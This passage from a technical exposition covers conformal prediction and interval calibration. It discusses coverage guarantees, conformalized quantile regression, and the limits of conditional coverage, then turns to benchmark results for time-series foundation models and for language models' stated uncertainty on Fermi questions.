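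A hospital that wants more assurance about its own calibration set can use a higher-ranked error. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th gives a 97.5% chance that long-run coverage will be at least 90%. The tradeoff is that average coverage rises to 95% and the intervals get wider.

Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives new proofs of guarantees for a fixed calibration set. The simplest one, which Vovk had already proved, is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of set,

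coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

In Duchi's proof, coverage can fall more than γ below the nominal level only if q is so low that a new score has less than a 1 − α − γ chance of falling at or below it. But at least a share 1 − α of the calibration scores fall at or below q, so the share of low scores in the calibration set would have to exceed its expected value by at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of independent results exceeds its expected value by a given amount, and here the bound is e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives the formula.

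With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 5%, the formula allows coverage to fall 3.9 points below any nominal level. That is tolerable for 90% intervals, whose coverage would be at least 86.1%. But coverage of 99% intervals could be as low as 95.1%, which means they could miss nearly five times as often as claimed.

Duchi therefore proves a second bound that takes the level into account. For large n, the shortfall it allows is roughly proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n), which is much smaller when misses are rare. With the same 1,000 cases, coverage is at least 87.2% at the 90% level and 97.7% at the 99% level. The Beta distribution gives tighter limits, about 88.4% and 98.4%, so it is the better choice for the basic recipe. Duchi's approach is useful because it extends to procedures whose thresholds vary with the inputs, which have no such exact formula.

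These results for a single calibration set require independent cases, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeability. Suppose a hospital has exactly 100 patients, calibrates on 99 chosen at random, and predicts the recovery time of the last. The patients are exchangeable, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the last patient's actual recovery time. But once the hospital has chosen its 99, only one patient is left, so coverage for that calibration set is either 0% or 100%.

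The split version also has an advantage over full conformal prediction here. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, full conformal prediction may have poor coverage for the particular data a developer has, even when the cases are independent.

### Intervals that vary in width

When the score is the size of the error, every interval has the same width, 2q. In the hospital example, a patient with a routine operation and a patient with several complications would both get an interval 8.4 days wide, although the second patient's recovery is much harder to predict.

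One remedy is to train a second model to predict how large the error will be, and divide each error by that prediction to get the score. Intervals are then wider where the second model predicts large errors. The weakness of this approach, according to *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019), is that the second model has to learn from the first model's errors on the training cases. If the first model is a neural network, it may fit those cases almost perfectly, and its errors on them are then a poor guide to where it will go wrong on new cases.

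Their alternative starts with a quantile model, whose 5% and 95% estimates serve as a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each case. The model learns these bounds by minimizing an asymmetric penalty. For the upper bound, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the estimate and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Like the interval score, this penalty is lowest on average when only 5% of outcomes lie above the upper bound.

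Because the estimated bounds may be wrong, conformalized quantile regression corrects them on the calibration set. For a true value y, the score is

max(l − y, y − u)

This score is the distance from y to the nearer bound, positive if y lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. Suppose the model predicts 5 to 7 days for a routine patient and 10 to 30 days for a complicated one. If the routine patient takes 8 days, the score is 1, because 8 is one day above the upper bound. If the complicated patient takes 22 days, the score is −8, because 22 is inside the range and 8 days from the nearer bound, 30.

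The developer then finds q as before and reports the interval from l − q to u + q. If q is 1.5, new patients with the same two ranges get intervals of 3.5 to 8.5 days and 8.5 to 31.5 days. If the model's ranges were too wide, q is negative and every interval shrinks. The same proof applies, because the new interval contains y exactly when the score is at most q. The bounds l and u can also come from a language model's verbalized interval.

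Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals and concrete strength. They split each dataset at random 20 times, each time using 80% of the cases for training and calibration and testing 90% intervals on the rest. The table gives averages over all the datasets, with widths in multiples of the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Width, neural network | Coverage, neural network | Width, random forest | Coverage, random forest |
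|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 2.16 | 89.9% | 2.24 | 90.0% |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 90.0% | 1.82 | 90.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% | 1.41 | 90.3% |
| Quantile model without correction | 1.49 | 88.5% | 2.23 | 92.6% |

All the conformal methods produced intervals that contained the true value close to 90% of the time, as the theorem implies, and conformalized quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals. Without correction, the neural network's intervals missed the true value slightly too often, while those of the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, were too wide. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the researchers also tuned which quantiles the model should estimate before correcting them, which they suggest explains part of the gain.

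The shortfall can be much larger than 1.5 points. Romano and colleagues cite other tests of quantile networks in which the coverage of 95% intervals ranged from the claimed 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. A developer who relies on an uncorrected network can't know in advance whether its coverage will be close to 95% or far below it.

Other researchers combined quantile models with conformal prediction at about the same time. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tested one such method against that of Romano and colleagues on simulated and real data, and found that the Romano method typically gave narrower intervals.

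The standard version controls only the total rate of misses, so all of them could fall on the same side. That would be a problem for a hospital if patients who stay longer than expected cause more trouble than those who leave early. Romano and colleagues describe a version that calibrates each bound separately and limits misses to 5% on each side. In their experiments, it increased the average interval width for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

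Both versions shift a given end of every patient's interval by the same number of days. If the quantile model's ranges are too narrow for complicated patients and too wide for routine ones, this correction can bring the overall coverage rate to 90% while the complicated patients' intervals still miss too often.

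## Why average coverage does not protect the single case

Conformal prediction guarantees that its 90% intervals are right nine times in ten across all patients, but a patient with several complications would want that rate to hold for patients just like them. Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that no method can guarantee this for every case without further assumptions, unless its intervals are uselessly wide. This result applies when inputs such as age or blood pressure vary continuously.

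### The impossibility theorem

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani restate the theorem in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. If a method guarantees at least 90% coverage at almost every input value, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input value, except those that occur with positive probability.

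The proof relies on a second population that looks the same as the first in the data. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and only one patient in a million has inputs inside a tiny region around the new patient's. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 records comes from that region. Suppose a second hospital is identical except that recovery times inside the region are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 days. The guarantee has to hold there too, so the new patient's interval at the second hospital must include, on average, at least 90% of that range, or 9,000 days.

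The data can't distinguish the two hospitals unless a record comes from the region, and the chance of that is 0.1%. The method's interval at the first hospital must therefore also average at least 8,990 days in length, even if every patient there recovers within a month. The same argument works with any larger number in place of 10,000 days, so the average length must be infinite.

Barber and colleagues note that a method can meet a 90% coverage requirement by returning the whole number line nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time, but a patient would learn nothing from either result.

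The argument fails if the only input is the patient's ward, because every ward has many records. It also fails if patients with similar inputs are known to have similar recovery times, because the records of similar patients are then informative. Under smoothness assumptions of this kind, researchers have proved that coverage for each case approaches the nominal level as the data grow, but not that it reaches that level at any particular sample size. A given system may also have good coverage for every patient, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee of such coverage that holds for all distributions.

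### Guarantees for every large subgroup

A hospital might settle for less, and ask for 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of its patients. One way to get this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at a higher level. If α is the allowed share of misses and δ is the smallest subgroup's share of patients, the level is

1 − αδ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 99.5%

At 99.5% coverage, about 50 of every 10,000 patients have intervals that miss the true value. Even if all 50 belong to one subgroup of 500 patients, 90% of the intervals in that subgroup are correct.

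This is an expensive solution. With normally distributed errors of constant spread, a 99.5% interval is about 1.7 times as wide as a 90% interval, and the calibration set needs at least 199 cases instead of 9. Barber and colleagues proved that hardly anything better exists. For continuous inputs, the average width of any method with the subgroup guarantee is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

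(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

where L(p) is the smallest average width that would give coverage p if the true distribution were known. The first factor is never less than 1 − α, and L increases with the coverage required. With α = 0.1, a method can therefore save at most 10% of the width of the best possible 99.5% intervals. Methods that do save something return an empty interval for some patients at random, which is no help to those patients. With normal errors of constant spread, the saving is zero.

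The requirement is so hard to meet because it covers every conceivable subgroup. When inputs are continuous, no two patients match exactly, so the patients who share some peculiar set of input values could be mostly those whose intervals miss the true value. A real patient would care more about coverage among similar people.

Barber and colleagues therefore consider guarantees for a restricted collection of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Their method finds every group in the collection that contains the new patient and has enough calibration cases, computes an error threshold for each, and uses the largest. This guarantees coverage for any collection, but the intervals may be very wide if the collection is too rich.

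The VC dimension measures how rich the set of groups is. It is the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups defined by distance, it is one more than the number of recorded characteristics. A hospital with 1,000 cases and 2,001 numerical characteristics per patient would again have to use the 99.5% solution, at least if it wants a guarantee that assumes only exchangeability. The method gives close to the best possible widths for its type of interval when the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(ln n)². For 5% subgroups, that quantity is about 1 with 1,000 calibration cases and about 38 with 100,000. Ten characteristics give a VC dimension of 11, so even "patients similar to this one" can require a very large set of records.

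### Separate calibration for named groups

If the hospital can name a few groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately, a method called group-wise or Mondrian conformal prediction. The hospital sorts the calibration patients into groups, finds the error threshold within each, and uses the threshold from the new patient's group. The usual proof then applies within each group.

Suppose 80% of patients are routine, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 days, and 20% are complicated, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 20 days. With plenty of calibration cases, the three approaches compare as follows.

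| Method | Width, routine | Width, complicated | Coverage, routine | Coverage, complicated | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 90% level | 20 days | 20 days | 100% | 50% | 20 days |
| One threshold, 99.5% level | 39 days | 39 days | 100% | 97.5% | 39 days |
| Separate thresholds, 90% level | 3.6 days | 36 days | 90% | 90% | 10.1 days |

Separate calibration halves the average width here and fixes the undercoverage. The complicated patients get much wider intervals because the model predicts their recovery poorly.

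*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (Archambault, 2026) applies this kind of calibration to radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. A neural network predicts the radiation dose in each voxel, a small cube of the scanned body. Archambault gives each patient a single score, because counting voxels as separate cases would guarantee coverage only for the average voxel. When that score is the patient's worst voxel error, a 90% level means the intervals contain the true dose in every voxel for at least 90% of patients. These intervals were conservative, and requiring them to cover only a set share of voxels made them narrower. Calibrating anatomical regions separately narrowed the intervals in some regions and gave each region its own guarantee.

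The main difficulty with calibrating each group separately is the number of labeled cases required. At the recommended 1,000 or so cases per calibration, ten groups need about 10,000. Dividing patients by two sexes, five age bands and four diagnoses makes 40 groups, which need about 40,000. If one group contains only 1% of patients, a random sample would need about 100,000 records to include 1,000 from that group, although the hospital could collect extra cases from it.

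### Overlapping groups and reweightings

Patients belong to many groups at once, and separate calibration requires groups that don't overlap. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès removed this restriction in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). The user chooses a class of weight functions w, and the method aims to satisfy, for every w in the class,

average of w(X) × (hit − 0.9) = 0

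where X stands for the patient's inputs and "hit" is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. If w is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the equation requires 90% coverage among patients over 70. If w increases with age, it requires 90% coverage in a population where older patients are proportionally more common.

The method replaces the single threshold with a formula, such as 5 days, plus 4 if the patient is over 70, plus 3 if the patient has diabetes. It fits the formula with the same asymmetric penalty as a quantile model. At the best fit, changing the term for any group can't lower the penalty, so about 10% of the scores in each group lie above their thresholds. To extend this to the new patient, the method adds that patient's unknown score to the fit and tries each possible value, as in full conformal prediction. A recovery time belongs in the interval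 if its score doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with that score included.

In this example, coverage is 90% among patients over 70 and 90% among patients with diabetes, but it may differ among patients over 70 who have diabetes unless the hospital adds them as another group.

Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, studies a simpler variant that fits the thresholds once on held-out data, but more groups still require more data. Areces, Cheng and colleagues report in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* that no method can guarantee that the gap between actual and desired coverage shrinks faster than √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the collection of groups and n is the number of cases. Doubling d therefore requires about twice as many cases to keep the error the same, and halving the error requires four times as many.

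### The dispute over marginal guarantees

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized conformal prediction in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* summarizes his objections and replies to them. One objection is that people want coverage for the case in front of them, which marginal coverage doesn't provide. Hullman accepts this but thinks Recht overlooks methods that calibrate by class or achieve a relaxed form of conditional coverage.

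Hullman is right about groups named in advance. In the hospital example, separate calibration raised coverage for complicated patients from 50% to 90%. But that 90% is still an average, and some complicated patients may be much harder to predict than others, so the objection still applies to differences within a group. Using smaller groups reduces the problem only as long as each group has enough cases.

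In *On conformal prediction*, Cherian, who helped develop the method for overlapping groups, asks whether coverage for each single case is the right goal. If a model labels images and the pixels determine the correct label, nothing about the label is random once the image is known. For a fixed calibration set, the answer for that image is then either right or wrong, so requiring at least 90% coverage for each image amounts to requiring 100%. The same is true when a language model estimates how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. For questions like these, a 90% rate makes sense only over a group of questions, and the dispute is about which group to use.

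Recht also points out that people often want intervals to act on them, and that acting can change the outcomes. If the hospital sends nurses to the homes of patients with long predicted recoveries, those patients may recover sooner, and the errors in its old records will no longer be a good guide to the errors in new predictions. Fixing the groups in advance doesn't help, because exchangeability fails inside each group. The objection is much weaker when the action doesn't change the outcome, such as reserving beds.

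According to Hullman, Recht also complains that conformal prediction research focuses too much on coverage guarantees and neglects width, since two data points are enough to produce sets with 95% coverage. That is true, though intervals from so few cases are infinitely wide. Group guarantees don't limit width either, so the hospital still has to measure it. Separate calibration at least shows which patients get intervals too wide to be useful.

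The sharpest disagreement is about whether people need intervals at all. Recht argues that if a decision can be corrected later, it "almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct." One commenter on Hullman's post replied that many medical decisions are hard to correct. Another described a candidate forecast to win 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Someone who saw only the 49% would predict a loss, although the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning.

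Hullman's example is a doctor who uses a neural network to diagnose skin conditions. A set of possible diagnoses might remind a hurried doctor of one they had missed, and a larger set signals more uncertainty. Hullman doesn't claim to know whether a coverage guarantee leads to better decisions than a plain list of the model's top few guesses. A third commenter cited a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the trial is evidence for letting the size vary with the difficulty of the case, but it doesn't show that the guarantee itself helped.

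In a later post, *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) extends the criticism to prediction intervals in general, arguing that the stated probability depends on modeling decisions nobody can verify. Recht also doubts that intervals for economic growth change policy, and says people would rather know how to recover if the forecast is wrong. The objection about modeling is strong for a 95% interval for next year's growth, because next year may not resemble the years used to set the width. It is weaker for a hospital that draws its calibration cases at random from the same patients whose outcomes it wants to predict, because the probability then comes from the random draw, whether or not the model is correct.

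### One small calibration set

Recht also objects that the guarantee averages over calibration sets, while a user has only one. Cherian largely concedes this. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% level, the conformal correction (multiplying by n + 1 instead of n) raises average coverage by only about one percentage point, which is small compared with the variation between calibration sets. Cherian concludes that the correction matters most for high confidence levels and small calibration sets. In other cases, the main benefit comes from choosing a good score and keeping the calibration cases out of training.

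Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this variation can endanger patients. Researchers often advertise that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. But a clinic's long-run coverage would match the average only if the clinic recalibrated often on fresh cases, and Kladny and colleagues expect most clinics to calibrate once and then use the system on many patients.

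Researchers tested this on images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. After training the model on 10,000 images, they calibrated it many times on small sets and measured the coverage that each set produced. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem implies. But with only 10 calibration images, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

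The result agrees with the theory. With 10 cases and a 90% level, the largest error sets the threshold, and the chance that coverage falls below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The average guarantee therefore means little for a clinic with 10 cases. Kladny and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful only with very large sets. With 200 independent cases, coverage has a 95% chance of being at least about 86%, which may be good enough for many purposes.

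Fixing groups in advance makes this problem worse, because each group has fewer calibration cases. If a hospital splits 200 cases evenly among 20 groups, each group has 10, and about four of the groups are likely to have coverage below 85%. The chance that at least one does is nearly 99%.

Using a higher-ranked error again gives more assurance. If the hospital uses the largest error in each group, 29 cases give a 95% chance that coverage in that group is at least 90%. For a 95% chance that all 20 groups reach 90%, it needs 57 cases in each, or 1,140 in total. Average coverage would then be about 98%, and the intervals would be correspondingly wide.

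## Benchmark tests of numerical prediction models

Many prediction models output intervals directly, with no conformal step and no guarantee of how often the intervals will contain the truth. Researchers measure this by running the models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of datasets with known outcomes.

### How models produce intervals

For each case, a neural network can output a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ. Developers usually train such a network by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the training outcomes most probable. A flexible network fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so σ tends to be too small. If the standard deviation of errors on new cases is 1.5 times σ, the 90% intervals contain about 73% of outcomes. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties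 in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) reports that the share of outcomes inside 90% intervals from models trained this way typically differs from 90%.

The assumption that errors are normally distributed can also be wrong. Suppose σ is correct, but errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which very large errors are more common. The 90% interval then contains 93.5% of outcomes, while the 99% interval contains 97.9% and so misses about twice as often as claimed.

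A quantile model assumes no such shape. Developers train it with the pinball loss, the asymmetric penalty that Romano and colleagues used. For an outcome y and an estimate q of the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability τ, the loss is

pinball loss = max{τ(y − q), (τ − 1)(y − q)}

At τ = 0.9, the pinball loss is 1.8 for an estimate 2 days too low and 0.2 for one 2 days too high, so the average loss is lowest when nine outcomes in ten lie below the estimate q. Adding the pinball losses for the two ends of an interval and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score.

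The intended share of training outcomes falls between the model's quantile curves, but a flexible model can overfit those cases, and fewer new outcomes will then fall between the curves. Quantiles also describe only the noise in the outcomes. Where training cases are sparse, both curves may be far from the true quantiles, and the loss does not force the gap between them to widen.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately, for example on different random resamples of the data. The spread of their predictions measures how much the result depends on the training data, but not how noisy the outcomes are. If 100 models all predict between 9.5 and 10.5 days for a patient, but similar patients take anywhere from 5 to 15 days, most outcomes will fall outside the range of predictions. Developers can account for this noise by having each model output a variance too. Even then, models trained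 on the same flawed records may make similar predictions that are all wrong.

### Recalibration

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposed a correction for any regression model. For each held-out case, the developer calculates the probability that the model assigned to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. In a calibrated model, 5% of these probabilities are 5% or less, half are 50% or less, and so on. The developer then fits an increasing curve that maps each probability level to the share of held-out cases with probabilities at or below that level.

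Suppose the held-out cases give these results:

| Level predicted by the model | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes at or below that quantile | 5% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 95% |

The range between the model's 5% and 95% quantiles contains 76% of outcomes, with 12% falling below it and 12% above. To get a 90% interval, the developer instead reports the model's 1% and 99% quantiles, because 5% of outcomes fall below the first and 95% below the second. For a normal forecast with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 2 days, this widens the interval from 6.7–13.3 days to 5.3–14.7 days.

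Kuleshov and colleagues prove that their recalibration procedure gives calibrated intervals when there is enough held-out data. The procedure adds more width to intervals that were already wide, whereas conformalized quantile regression moves each end by a fixed distance.

Recalibration corrects average coverage, but it applies the same curve to every case. Suppose errors are as large as the model indicates in half the cases and twice as large in the other half. The original 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time in the first half and 59% in the second. Recalibration raises the average to 90%, but coverage is about 99% in the first half and 81% in the second.

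### Separating noise from model uncertainty

To widen the intervals that need it most, a method has to estimate where the model is unreliable. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, do this by estimating two sources of uncertainty separately. Their interval around a prediction f(x) is

f(x) ± (γ₁ × noise(x) + γ₂ × model uncertainty(x))

Quantile models fitted to the main prediction's errors provide the noise term, and the spread of an ensemble provides the model uncertainty. For each candidate ratio of γ₂ to γ₁, the method finds the smallest γ₁ at which the intervals contain the required share of held-out outcomes. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss.

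In simulations with one input and a 90% coverage target, quantile intervals had good coverage where data were plentiful but too little where data were sparse. Ensemble intervals, scaled to the right average coverage, were slightly too narrow where data were plentiful and much too wide elsewhere. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout.

On 17 real datasets, with 95% intervals scaled to equal coverage, the ensemble's intervals were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and an ordinary quantile method's were 28.3% wider. Intervals from quantile models fitted to the prediction errors, like those inside CLEAR, were only 3% wider, so most of CLEAR's advantage in width over ordinary quantile regression comes from modeling the errors rather than from adding the ensemble. The ensemble still seems to help make the intervals wide where they need to be, since the pinball loss was 9.4% higher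 without it.

The ratio of model uncertainty to noise also changed as one would expect in a study of house prices in Ames, Iowa. It was 0.03 when the researchers used two features of each house, 7.7 when they used all the features, and about 250 when they used all the features but only a fifth of the training data.

The standard version chooses both weights on the same held-out cases, so the usual conformal proof doesn't apply. The researchers also tested a version that uses separate cases for each step. All their calibration sets had at least 150 cases, and they warn that the weights could overfit on smaller sets.

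### Forecasts for unfamiliar series

Time-series foundation models are networks that developers train on a large and varied collection of series, such as electricity loads and retail sales, and then apply to new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them and found that they were better calibrated than two baselines and that their intervals did not tend to be too narrow or too wide. Results from 2026 show that this doesn't hold for every such model.

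The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals in *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026), *MORPHEUS-2.0* (Aakriti, Cherukumalli and colleagues, 2026) and *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026). All three used GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 configurations, each combining a dataset, a sampling frequency and a short, medium or long horizon. Morpheus-2.0's training data included the benchmark's training split, so only the forecast periods were new to it.

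| Model | Coverage of 80% intervals | Averaged over | What the model feeds back in long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCast | 68.0% | forecast points | median |
| Morpheus-2.0, single encoder | 49.3% | configurations | median |
| Morpheus-2.0 Multiscale | 75.7% | configurations | median |
| t0-alpha | 78.4% | forecast points | five quantiles |

TinyCast, which is small enough to run on a microcontroller, forecasts 48 steps at a time, adds the median forecast to the history as if it were an observation, and then forecasts the next 48. The later intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty in the earlier blocks. If an interval with 80% coverage at the end of the first block never widened after that, its coverage for a series that moves like a random walk would fall to about 64% at the end of the second block and 48% at the end of the fourth. TinyCast's actual coverage was 83.0% at short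 horizons, 67.4% at medium and 60.0% at long.

Since the long-horizon datasets might be harder, Steinhauser repeated the comparison on the 14 datasets that appear at all three horizons. The gap between short and long horizons grew from 23.0 to 25.9 points, so the mix of datasets doesn't explain it. Feeding back a sampled quantile instead of the median widened the intervals by 16% and raised long-horizon coverage to 66.3%, which removed about a third of the shortfall. The rest could come from quantiles that are too close together to begin with or from uncertainty still lost between blocks. The second explanation is more likely because coverage is good at short horizons. Recalibration could do little here, because it would have to select quantiles beyond 10% and 90%, the outermost ones TinyCast provides.

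The single Morpheus-2.0 encoder's median forecasts had smaller errors than those of Chronos-2, a widely used foundation model, but its 80% intervals contained less than half of the outcomes. Aakriti and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow rather than off-center. Morpheus-2.0 and t0-alpha were both trained with the pinball loss, so the choice of loss can't by itself explain their difference in coverage.

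Morpheus-2.0 Multiscale combines five encoders by averaging their probability distributions, with weights that depend on the series. If two encoders give normal forecasts with 80% intervals of 90–110 and 110–130, averaging the endpoints gives 100–120, which is no wider than either interval. Averaging the distributions with equal weights gives about 93–127. This widens the interval where the encoders disagree, so it helps only to the extent that their disagreement reflects the missing uncertainty. Coverage still fell slightly as the forecast horizon lengthened, from 76.9% to 73.8%.

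The t0-alpha model forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass. For longer horizons, it continues five versions of the forecast, one for each quantile it outputs, so some of the uncertainty carries forward. Its coverage was 78.4% over all forecast points and 77.7% averaged over datasets.

These results apply only to intervals within the range of quantiles that the model learned. When a user requests the 1% or 99% quantile, the released software returns the 10% or 90% quantile instead. A requested 98% interval is therefore the same as the 80% interval, and it contains 78.4% of outcomes. Meyer and colleagues extended the tails with exponential curves, which raised the 98% interval's coverage to 96.8%. On a subset of 12 datasets, Chronos-2's 80% intervals contained only 74.4% of outcomes, but its 98% intervals contained 97.5%, since its training included the 1% and 99% quantiles.

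### A test on household electricity

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared 24 model configurations on records from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, which are very unlikely to be in any foundation model's training data. Each configuration made 54,720 forecasts, up to 30 days ahead. For the first week, 80% intervals from three foundation models contained 78% to 81% of outcomes, while those from ensembles of decision trees contained 73% to 74%.

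The tree ensembles' low coverage probably comes more from how Neupane built their intervals than from the trees. The trees predicted only a median, and Neupane added intervals by split conformal prediction, using errors from eight past 30-day windows. Each house and number of days ahead has its own interval width, so each width is based on only eight errors. Standard split conformal prediction would use the largest of the eight (rank ⌈0.8 × 9⌉ = 8), for an expected coverage of 8/9, or 89%. Neupane describes taking the empirical 80% quantile, which under the usual interpolation lies between the sixth and seventh smallest errors. By the same reasoning, expected coverage is then about 6.6/9, or 73%. Omitting the correction for small samples could therefore explain the entire shortfall, although changes in demand over time may also have contributed.

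Here too, coverage depended on how the intervals widened with the forecast horizon. A simple rule repeated the last day's consumption and widened its intervals with the square root of the number of days ahead. Those intervals had 99% coverage over the 30-day forecasts but were far too wide to be useful. When Neupane gave weather data to DeepAR, a recurrent network, its intervals didn't widen enough, and coverage fell from 78% on day 1 to 52% on day 30. Neupane found signs that much of the weather record was one year's readings used three times, so the network probably received the wrong weather for the test period.

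### From a benchmark average to a single use

A benchmark average depends on how the researchers weight its parts. TinyCast's 68.0% counts every forecast point equally, so configurations with long horizons affect it most. If its three horizon figures were typical of the 55 short, 21 medium and 21 long configurations, counting each configuration equally would give about 75%. The 2026 paper *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also warns that conclusions can depend on the horizon and on how researchers combine results. Someone who needs only the next 48 steps wouldn't encounter TinyCast's feedback problem.

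Meyer and colleagues found that t0-alpha's quantiles tended to be too low on datasets with few forecast steps. Pooling all the points concealed this tendency. They also note that a model could ignore recent history and still be calibrated if it always output the long-run distribution of the series.

A yearly average can also hide large errors in a single week. In Erbil, the error of Neupane's main combined forecast more than doubled between the forecasts made on November 24 and December 1, 2024, when the heating season began abruptly. None of the models predicted the jump.

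The version of a model in use may also differ from the one in the benchmark. Steinhauser measured TinyCast's coverage with the full-precision model, but the chip runs a compressed version, whose interval score was 12.7% worse.

Benchmarks are more informative about faults that come from a model's design. Software that returns the 90% quantile instead of the 99% quantile will do so for any series, and a model that feeds only its median forecast back in as input discards uncertainty whenever a forecast runs past one block. Users can check for these faults before collecting any data.

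To estimate coverage for a particular use, the user still needs past forecasts and outcomes from that use. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) points out that because foundation models need no local training data, most of the local history can go toward calibration. A home with two years of daily readings could supply about 700 one-day-ahead errors, though these would provide less information than 700 independent errors because errors on nearby days are often correlated.

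## Language models tested on questions with known answers

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked language models hundreds of questions with known answers and checked the models' stated uncertainty against the answers. The models' intervals usually contained the truth much less often than claimed, though on one set of questions they were too wide.

### Answers in powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues built their FermiEval benchmark from Fermi questions used in the Science Olympiad, a competition for American school students. Fermi questions ask for rough estimates, like the question about pennies covering Pennsylvania. The researchers tested models on 500 questions and set another 500 aside for correcting the intervals.

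The recorded answers and the models' bounds were all whole powers of ten, and a model could give the same power for both bounds if it was confident enough. Replies had to stay under 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for working out an answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had these results:

| Level requested | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 63% | 59% | 64% |

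Averaged over several models, 99% intervals contained the recorded answer about 65% of the time.

With 500 questions, each of GPT-4o-mini's coverage rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences between them could easily be chance. The requested confidence level seems to have had little effect on the intervals. For a normal distribution, a 99% interval is 1.57 times as wide as a 90% interval. If GPT-4o-mini had widened its 90% intervals by that factor, and its errors were normally distributed, coverage would have risen from 63% to about 84%. The bounds had to be whole powers of ten, which can hide a small increase in width and may partly explain why coverage did not rise that much.

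Many of the misses were also large. At the 99% level, the interval score adds 200 for each power of ten between the interval and the answer, and GPT-4o-mini's average score was about 238. Unless its intervals were enormously wide, its misses must have averaged around three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000. A few questions with extreme answers may account for much of that average, since the researchers kept answers as large as 10¹⁰⁰.

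These results are weak evidence about current models. Epstein and colleagues chose small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. They call the third model xAI's Grok-3-mini, but their table of scores lists a version of Grok 4 Fast, so it is unclear which they tested. Three open-source models also gave intervals that contained the truth less often than requested.

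A bigger problem is that at least one answer in the key is wrong. The key gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometers, and a penny is 19 millimeters across, so about 2,750 pennies fit on a square meter. Covering the state would take more than 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies, over 30 times the recorded answer. A model that did this calculation and answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be scored as a miss.

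For such errors to explain the whole shortfall at the 99% level, about a third of the recorded answers would have to be badly wrong. An answer key with that many errors would also keep coverage near 65% at every confidence level the researchers requested, which is similar to the pattern they found. The paper gives only four examples, including the penny question, and that is too few to estimate how common the errors are.

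Rounding, by contrast, can raise measured coverage. If a model answers "10¹² to 10¹³" and the exact value is 2 × 10¹³, the value is outside the interval but counts as a hit because it rounds to 10¹³. FermiEval's coverage figures could therefore be too low or too high, and stronger evidence requires questions with more reliable reference answers.

### Population statistics

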